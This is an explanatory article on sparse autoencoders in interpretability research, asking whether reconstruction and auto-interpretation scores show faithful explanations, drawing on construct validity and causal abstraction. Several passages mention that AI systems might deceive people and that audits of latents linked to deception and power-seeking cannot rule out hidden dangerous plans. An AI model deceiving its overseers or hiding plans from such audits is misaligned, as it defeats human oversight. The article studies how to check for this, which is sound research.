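# Do interpretability metrics measure faithfulness? Reconstruction fidelity, automatic interpretation scores and construct validity

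## What are sparse autoencoders, and what are their scores taken to show?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts chosen from a large learned set. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by studying its internals. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives safety as a motive, because people do not understand why AI systems make the decisions they do, and future systems might deceive people. Someone who could read a system's internal activity would have a way to check.

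The value of the check depends on whether the parts are the variables the network uses. If they are only a convenient redescription, an explanation built from them may be wrong even though it reads just as well. Researchers have no direct way to tell which is the case, so they score SAEs on quantities they can measure, and they disagree about how much a good score proves.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

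A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which later layers use. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the list has 512 entries.

An activation can be read one number at a time. At some points in a network, each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. Some neurons stand for one thing, but these seem to be rare in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older example from an image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers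 call such neurons polysemantic, and a reader learns very little from knowing that one is active.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a possible cause. A feature here is a variable that the network itself represents or uses. The explanation assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, which is the superposition hypothesis. Reading off one feature would then also pick up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that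 only a few are active at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two on-off features are stored in a single number, h. The first feature adds 1 to h when it is on, and the second subtracts 1, so the sign of h shows which feature is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is zero, as it is when neither is on. If each feature is on for one token in a hundred, independently of the other, both are on for one token in ten thousand. The rule for recovering the features from h has to be nonlinear, because a linear rule misses half of each feature's variance however rare the features are.

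Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn such schemes. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network has packed in more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that two neurons will both respond to the same two features if the features' directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons. Some features also may not be single directions. Some evidence, still contested, suggests that some models represent the days of the week on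 a circle. An SAE will produce a decomposition whether or not its assumptions hold, so producing one is not evidence for them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition would explain why neurons are hard to read. If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, a program might be able to learn that list from enough activations. Cunningham and colleagues aimed to learn a list that contains a direction approximately equal to each unknown feature direction in the network.

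Training begins with a large sample of activations from one place in the network. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. For each activation x, the encoder computes one number for each entry in the list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a learned matrix, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of E is a pattern to match against x, and the offset sets how good the match has to be. The units whose values make up z are the latents. A latent is active on a token when its value is above zero, and on any given token most latents are at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

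x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one latent's direction. The rebuilt activation x̂ is a fixed baseline c plus the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value.

Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make this loss small, on average over the sample:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The left-hand term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active latent cost something, and the number λ sets how much. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and a worse reconstruction. (The directions in D need a fixed length, or some equivalent rule. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking the values in z and stretching the directions to match.)

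Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token. The penalty sums the latents' values instead of counting the active ones, because a count provides no gradient for training. It also pulls the values of active latents towards zero, even when larger values would give a better reconstruction.

The loss depends only on x, not on what the network goes on to do with it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the latents could therefore, in theory, reflect patterns in the text and have no bearing on how the network functions. They deliberately kept the encoder simple, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the network cannot read itself, whereas an encoder that resembles one of the network's own layers should be about as powerful as the network. This argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers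 who repeated it left it to be tested empirically.

Most later designs change the rule for which latents may be active. Five come up again and again in the evidence:

- ReLU is the original design, with the loss given above.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and the designer chooses L0 directly.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so the average is fixed but one token can use more latents than another.
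- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the earliest latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose *SAEBench* benchmark compares SAE designs, observe that most improvements to these designs aimed for better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. For example, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports reconstruction and sparsity but does not directly test whether people can interpret the latents. It says they should be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar.

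### How many latents?

The designer also has to choose the number of latents, or dictionary width. The theory doesn't determine this number, because the number of features is unknown. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. About 65% of the latents in the widest SAE were dead, meaning they never became active over 10 million tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead latents to 7% by changing the training.

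*Gemma Scope*, which presents a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns against reading these widths as counts of what the model knows. Many latents probably overlap, it says, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features.

Width also changes what the latents respond to. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of increasing width on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words in general, including "she", "her", "girl", and names such as Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a new latent specific to that name did so instead. Researchers call this absorption. In a related effect, splitting, separate latents for commas,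 full stops and question marks replace a general latent for punctuation.

The sparsity penalty explains both. Activating one specialised latent incurs a smaller penalty than activating a general and a specific latent together, and the specialised latent's direction can also carry the general information. But training a wider SAE on the story model presumably did not change whether the model treats Lily as a girl's name. The two dictionaries describe the same network but differ on whether it has a variable for "female", so at least one of them has a latent that is not a feature.

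### Why there are scores at all

Researchers can't test an SAE against known answers, as they can with most machine learning methods, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. They haven't settled on a definition of a feature either. Elhage and colleagues considered three and tentatively chose a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted this was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working. They tried a measure of the total information in the SAE and the data, but it did not generally match their own judgement of which latents made sense, so they relied on a mixture of signals that included inspection by eye.

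Researchers now use three kinds of score in place of the missing list. Variance explained measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction preserves. Spliced-in loss measures how well the network still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Both are measures of reconstruction fidelity. An automatic interpretation score measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of it.

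SAE developers have mostly been careful about how they interpret these numbers. Templeton and colleagues call the training loss only a proxy for their actual goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. They also concede in their abstract that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Karvonen and colleagues consider the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

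Researchers can also intervene on the network. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its mean, and see what changes. Bricken and colleagues did this with a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. They ran text through the network up to the latent's layer, subtracted the latent's contribution and let the rest of the network run. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responds to apostrophes, which reduced the prediction of the letter "s", as in "let's", more than any other.

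In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend ablating a latent by subtracting its direction from the original activation and leaving everything else in place, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If an experimenter instead replaces the activation with the SAE's full reconstruction minus the latent, the measured effect combines the ablation with the SAE's own errors.

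### From a score to an audit

Ablation takes work, and it tests one claim at a time. Scores are cheap enough to compute for every SAE that anyone trains, so they carry much of the weight when people argue that SAEs can help make AI safe. Written out, that argument goes:

1. The SAE scores high.
2. So its latents are the model's features.
3. So an explanation built from the latents is true of the model.
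4. So an auditor, someone who has to judge whether the model is safe, can rely on the explanation.

None of the three inferences is logically guaranteed. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between recovering the right features, describing them well, explaining the computation faithfully and being useful for a task. All four can occur together, but their definitions don't require it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, and they also deny that the levels form a chain of implications.

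*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the inference from high scores to real features as a fundamental premise of the method. The premise is that training an SAE for both good reconstruction and sparsity will make its learned directions line up with the model's own. Gao and colleagues had already pointed to a limiting case where this fails. An SAE of unlimited width could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with one latent active per token, the best scores available, but its dictionary would have no structure. Real SAEs are nowhere near that limit, so how well the premise holds for them is an empirical question. Korznikov and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known features, where three of the four designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of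 the variance.

Even if the latents are features, an explanation also includes the claim that the network uses them, in certain steps, to produce its output. An activation can contain information that has little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a single neuron that detects French text raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model of 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one of 6.9 billion. Interventions help test whether the network uses a feature, but they can mislead in both directions. If the network has a backup route, removing a feature that it uses may change nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a pathway that had been inactive until the experimenters intervened, so the explanation that the edit seemed to support was wrong. For the top level on their scale, Shi and colleagues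 require an explanation to predict both the network's internal behavior and its output under changes that were not used to build the explanation.

Even a true explanation may not be what an auditor needs. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They also say their set of features is incomplete, so an auditor who finds no sign of a dangerous plan among the latents cannot conclude that the model has none. Testing whether these explanations help people catch real problems requires audits in which somebody already knows the answer. Success in such audits still wouldn't show that the explanations are true, since, as Lamsiyah and colleagues observe, a latent can be useful for controlling a model even when the account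 of what it does in the model is false.

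## What makes a measurement valid?

Psychologists faced this problem long before SAEs existed. Nobody can directly observe how anxious a person is, so there is no known true value to check an anxiety test against. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a developer should investigate before publishing a test. One idea from its work was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

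A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers cannot observe directly and infer from scores. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct. For SAE scores, the construct is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the variables and steps the network uses.

Construct validity matters when no outcome or set of test items fully defines the quality being measured, as is the case with faithfulness. Other tests can be validated without a construct. An employer who hires workers by how well they manipulate blocks only needs the scores to correlate with later job performance. A spelling test is valid if its words are a fair sample of the words pupils should know.

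### A network of predictions

In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. It isn't enough to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat at the news too. Further results support the anxiety interpretation. The test correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, whereas a test of ambition should correlate with both.

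A theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern, including the correlations near zero. Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of linked predictions a nomological network. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates the Greek root of "nomological" as "lawful". On their view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and each confirmed prediction adds support for interpreting the test as a measure of that construct.

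On this view, no single outcome settles whether a test is valid. A psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is no better as evidence than many test items. A test can even become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch (samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading), and the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. An SAE score could also become more trustworthy than inspection by eye, but it would need comparable regularities and a theory of why it works.

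A failed prediction, however, doesn't show whether the fault lies in one of the two tests or in the theory that links them.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this reasoning into a procedure in 1959. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science*, a page on an unsigned website about evaluating interpretability claims, gives the rule for two traits, i and j, and two methods, a and b:

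r(ia, ib) > r(ia, jb)

Two methods should agree more when they measure the same trait than when they measure different ones. The table also shows how closely one method's scores for different traits agree. If they agree very closely, the scores may mostly reflect the method rather than the traits.

Suppose a language model and people each grade descriptions of 500 latents on two traits: how well a description predicts which text activates the latent, and how well it predicts what changes in the output when someone amplifies the latent. The model's grades on the output trait correlate 0.4 with people's grades on that trait and only 0.2 with people's grades on the other trait, as we would expect if the model's grades measured the output trait. But if the model's own grades on the two traits correlate 0.8, both sets probably depend mostly on the same thing, such as how fluent the description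 is.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. It says researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores instead of how the attribute relates to other attributes.

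The two accounts disagree when scores correlate as expected but reflect the wrong construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes such a case. Researchers applied statistical models from human ability testing to language models' benchmark scores, hoping to extract the underlying capabilities, but they often extracted a proxy for parameter count instead. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so scores on different benchmarks correlate whether or not those benchmarks measure a shared capability. SAE scores can be confounded in the same way, because dictionary width and L0 can affect several of them at once.

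*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends the network account for language models. Freiesleben argues that the existence condition is very hard to meet because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that people associate with reasoning. Borsboom had objected that few if any psychological terms have a network rich enough to determine what they refer to. Freiesleben answers that this is a practical limit of testing people, whereas researchers can give the same language model any number of tests.

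That answer carries over to SAEs, since researchers can train hundreds of them and compute every score on each. But Freiesleben starts from an established theory of human abilities, Cattell–Horn–Carroll, which specifies how reasoning relates to working memory and other abilities. Interpretability has no comparable theory of what should correlate with faithfulness, or how strongly. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify validity either, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

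The existence condition seems less of a problem for faithfulness than for reasoning, because experimenters can intervene on a network and see which internal variables change its output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition of mechanistic interpretability that includes this condition, since it requires a valid explanation to refer to real entities within the model. But there may be no single right explanation. The Mechanistic Validity site cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues, who found several circuits (parts of a network proposed as the mechanism for a behaviour) that were equally faithful for the same task. Their tests may have been too weak to pick out the right circuit, but if there is no right circuit, a score can't measure how close an explanation is to it.

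The causal condition is harder to meet for some scores than for others. Variance explained, like the training loss, does not depend on what the network later does with the activations. Faithfulness could still affect the score indirectly, if the network's features give its activations a structure that only a dictionary of those features can rebuild with few latents. To test for that link, an experimenter could use artificial data with known features, replace correct directions in a dictionary with wrong ones while keeping width and L0 fixed, and see whether the score falls. Korznikov and colleagues found low recovery alongside high variance explained, which suggests that the link can be weak.

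Someone who holds the network view would instead list predictions before measuring anything. For instance, the score should rise with the success of ablation experiments and should not depend on which text sample the researcher used. Researchers would run some of the same experiments under either view, but the causal standard is stricter, because even a full set of good correlations does not satisfy it.

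Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane asked instead whether the evidence supports the inference drawn from a score. They treated validity as a property of an interpretation. This view suits SAE scores because each one is trivially a valid measure of something. Variance explained needs a defence only when someone uses it to conclude that the latents are features, and it needs a longer one when someone concludes that a model is safe. Kane's method is to write out the argument from the score to its use, state the assumption behind each step and test those assumptions. The four-step argument from a high score to a reliable audit has this form.

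Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Freiesleben reports Borsboom's objection that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say what would establish it. Freiesleben also objects that an account of inferences does little to clarify what the construct is.

Interpretability papers often don't state how their measurements support their claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what the papers' methods can establish. Roughly half the claims allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. The paper attributes this to unsettled vocabulary rather than bad results, since a verb such as "encodes" may or may not imply a causal role. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which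 its metrics would support a causal claim. A further audit of 30 papers by two human coders also found none, although some of its exact counts depended on the coding rules.

### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when only arbitrary details of the measurement change. For an SAE score, these details include the random seed used to initialize training, the sample of text, and the language model used to write descriptions.

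A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as judges of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same, and others changed how much the claim asserted, so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators decided which edits did which. With the judges set to a comparable level of stability, their verdicts held steady under 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed under only 31.9% of the substantive ones. A test of stability alone would miss this failure, since a judge that never changed its verdict would pass it.

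Low reliability, on the other hand, does limit validity, and the limit has a simple formula. Write a measured score X as T + E, where T is the average score over all the arbitrary choices and E is the error from the particular choices made. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Let Y be any outcome that the score is supposed to predict. If E is unrelated to both T and Y, it adds to the variance of X but not to its covariance with Y, so

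corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a score's correlation with any such outcome is at most the square root of the score's reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate at most 0.7 with faithfulness or with success in audits. If the measure of audit success is also noisy, with a reliability of 0.64, the observed correlation can be at most 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

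Reliability also depends on which SAEs are being compared. Suppose the true scores in a mixed collection have a standard deviation of 3 points and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The reliability is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the SAEs all share a single design, their true scores might have a standard deviation of only 1 point, and the same error would lower the reliability to 0.5 and the ceiling to about 0.71. A score that separates good designs from bad ones may therefore be of little use for choosing between two similar SAEs.

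Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the idea of a ceiling to the dictionaries, arguing that if two training runs produce different latents, neither set deserves much confidence. The worry is reasonable, but the formula is about scores. Two runs could learn different latents and still explain the same share of the variance. The score would then be highly reliable, with a ceiling near 1, and the disagreement between the dictionaries would be a separate reason for doubt. Agreement between them would not remove all doubt either, because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the same latent can recur in every run even if its description is wrong.

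### Testing an SAE score

Each traditional kind of validity evidence suggests an experiment.

- Content evidence concerns whether the test items fairly sample what the score is about. An automatic interpretation score should use randomly chosen latents, and texts on which they are weakly active as well as strongly active. The texts that activate a latent most reveal little about its moderate activity or its near misses.
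- Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of the same thing that rest on different assumptions. A researcher could score 100 SAEs by automatic interpretation and by ablation, then correlate the results. Agreement between variance explained and spliced-in loss would count for less, because both start from the same reconstruction.
- Discriminant evidence is a weak correlation where the theory predicts one. A researcher could try to predict an SAE's score from its width and L0 alone. If that works almost perfectly, the score adds little. Descriptions need a similar check, and Lamsiyah and colleagues mention one that tests whether a latent's description fits unrelated latents too.
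- Known-groups evidence comes from groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes to the church that its makers tested on churchgoers and non-churchgoers. Some overlap was fine, but finding no difference would have seriously challenged the scale. The equivalent for SAEs is to compare those trained on a trained network with those trained on a network of random weights.
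- Criterion evidence shows that a score predicts an outcome. Experimenters could plant the same flaw in several models, give auditors SAEs with different scores, and count how often each group finds the flaw.
- Evidence about consequences concerns what happens once people rely on the score. If designers select SAEs for variance explained over several rounds, do the results of ablation experiments improve as well? Auditors who see a high score might also skip other checks, which an experiment could measure.

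The criterion used to validate a metric may need validating too. When researchers know the true features, they usually count one as recovered if some latent's decoder direction closely matches it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) objects that the encoder, not the decoder, determines when a latent is active. A latent could therefore match a feature's direction but stay inactive when the feature is present.

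### What machine learning has borrowed

Chen and colleagues credit Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach (2021) with bringing this vocabulary into machine learning. Researchers have since applied it to language model benchmarks, where practice still falls well short. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

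Of the reviewed articles, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard was lenient, since reviewers accepted an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, the obvious way to look for convergent evidence. These percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers of the same article, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

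In their review, Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to test separately any skill that a task requires but is not supposed to measure. This applies to automatic interpretation, where a low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that the language models wrote or applied the description badly. Testing the language models on latents whose meaning the experimenter already knows would help to distinguish these two explanations.

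### Frameworks for interpretability

Several groups have written standards specifically for interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) recommends reporting results on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Does the importance that a method assigns to a component match the effect of intervening on it? | Correlation between assigned importance and measured effect |
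| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Loss recovered, unexplained variance |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablation, with control tasks |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

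Both measures of reconstruction fidelity assess completeness. (Loss recovered is spliced-in loss, rescaled.) Neither counts as evidence of causal validity or attribution faithfulness. Attribution faithfulness is narrower than general faithfulness because it concerns only how much each component matters.

Causal validity requires experiments on particular behaviours. Suppose that ablating a group of latents cuts a model's score on a task from 0.8 to 0.2. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the fraction of performance lost, which here is 0.75. Suppose the same ablation also lowers the score on each of two control tasks by 0.3. Specificity is the effect on the target task divided by the sum of the effects on all three tasks, which here is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. To test sufficiency, researchers replace everything outside the group and measure how much of the performance remains.

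Automatic interpretation scores come closest to the fifth dimension, but they match it only loosely. Barez and colleagues want to know whether people predict the model's behaviour better with an explanation than without one. Automatic scores replace the people with a language model, and the model's behaviour with the activity of one latent. Barez and colleagues concede that their metrics are not the only correct choice and that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis.

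The Mechanistic Validity site goes further and rates SAE latents, as a class, between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", its lowest tiers. Its *Case Studies* rates an account of how a toy network does modular addition as "Validated (within scope)". One criticism is that the evidence for SAE latents is circular, because researchers label a latent after looking at the texts that activate it most, then present the same texts as confirmation. Another is that researchers seldom rule out rival labels, so a "deception" latent might respond to formal language combined with negation. These arguments are worth considering, but the rating itself has little authority because the site names no author and its case study of SAEs reports no new experiments.

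Testing a label on new texts removes the circularity, but different labels can still pass the same test. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that drives the choice of a masculine word in Spanish might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. New texts with the same pattern would fit both labels equally well. Only texts that fit one label but not the other, such as one about a man who is not a doctor, can distinguish between them.

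Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate SAEs "maybe" on falsifiability, "no" on reproducibility and "maybe" on prediction, and none of the four families of methods they consider meets all three criteria. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Fazl Barez co-wrote both this paper and the November survey, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

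## What does it mean for an explanation of a model to be faithful?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from its "plausibility", which is how convincing people find it. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a false account of the model in a legal decision.

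An unfaithful explanation can improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model works, but users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task.

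Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was correct would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. This is a problem for inspection by eye, which Bricken and colleagues partly relied on. The rule seems too strict for hand-built networks, because the builder knows the steps, but that exception doesn't cover trained language models, whose steps nobody wrote.

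They also want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic can refute almost any method by finding one. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or set of inputs. They leave open how to define the scale, which could measure at least four things.

### Four senses of faithfulness

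In order of increasing strength, an explanation might:

- keep the information in the activation;
- give the same outputs as the network on ordinary inputs;
- give the same outputs as the network when an experimenter changes something inside both;
- have the same intermediate variables and steps as the network.

A very small network shows how these differ. Its task comes from an example in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs yes if either is above 3. Suppose it has three units. A is on when x is above 3, B is on when y is above 3, and N is on when A and B are both off. The network outputs yes when N is off. Suppose also that x is never smaller than y in ordinary inputs.

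Here are four explanations of how the network decides. All of them describe A and B correctly.

| Explanation | Keeps the information in A and B | Right outputs on ordinary inputs | Right outputs after changes inside | Right steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both": yes if A and B are both on | Yes | No | No | No |
| "A only": yes if A is on | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Counting": count how many of A and B are on; yes if the count is at least 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
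| "Neither": check whether A and B are both off; yes if they are not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Both" fails on the input (5, 1), where it predicts no but the network answers yes. "A only" is right on every ordinary input, because y is never above 3 unless x is too. An experimenter can show that "A only" is wrong by running the network on (5, 5) with A switched off. B is still on, so the network still answers yes, but "A only" predicts no.

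The network never computes a count, yet the "counting" explanation correctly predicts the output after any such change to A or B. It also does so when the experimenter treats N as the place where the network stores the count and copies N's state from one input to another. N cannot store the count, because it has only two states and is off both when one number is above 3 and when both are.

The SAE scores test the weaker senses of faithfulness. Variance explained tests whether the SAE preserves the information in the activation, and spliced-in loss tests whether it preserves the model's outputs on ordinary text. Neither tests what happens when someone changes a single latent, or whether the network computes with anything like the latents. An automatic interpretation score tests none of the four senses, because it evaluates a description of a latent rather than the latent's role in the network.

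*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the strongest sense of faithfulness. It defines a mechanistic explanation as one that goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. An SAE trained at one layer cannot provide this on its own, because it describes the network's state only at that layer.

Much of the older work on explanation only required an explanation to match the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests relied on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. "Counting" is a counterexample. LIME, a popular method, explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its outputs near a given input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically,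 however different their internals. LIME's proponents present this as an advantage, but it is a defect if the goal is to learn the steps a model takes to reach its output.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues' theory makes the stronger senses mathematically precise. It compares a network, L, with a simpler algorithm, H, that is supposed to explain it. An alignment assigns each variable of H to its own group of units in L, and it includes a rule, τ, that translates the states of those units into values of the variable. The alignment can ignore the remaining units. For an intervention i on the network, let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if

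τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in H. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, called the base, but sets some of its units to the states they have on another input, called the source. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is just accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness.

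An explanation can have a high IIA and still be incomplete, as "A only" shows. Ordinary inputs to the small network come in three kinds: neither number above 3, only x above 3, or both. If the three are equally common and the experimenter swaps A between all nine pairs of base and source, "A only" fails only on the pair where both numbers are above 3 in the base and neither is in the source. Its IIA is 8/9, or 89%, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. "Counting" scores 100%, but it would still fail full causal abstraction, because τ would have to translate a single state of N as both "one" and "two". IIA doesn't detect this because it compares only the outputs.

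In a trained network the experimenter also has to find the alignment. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The experimenter can't tell from the weights whether the network does this. Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the activations under which particular directions behave like the algorithm's variables, and it found one for this task.

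A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and the restriction is essential. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, these are that different inputs produce different activations and that each output can be produced by some activation. A powerful enough map can then work out the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and write back an activation that leads to the required output, so the alignment reflects the map's computation rather than the network's.

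They also showed this in practice, with nonlinear maps that reached an IIA of over 80% on the shapes task in networks with random weights. They then tested language models on indirect object identification, in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Their maps reached an IIA of 100% in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

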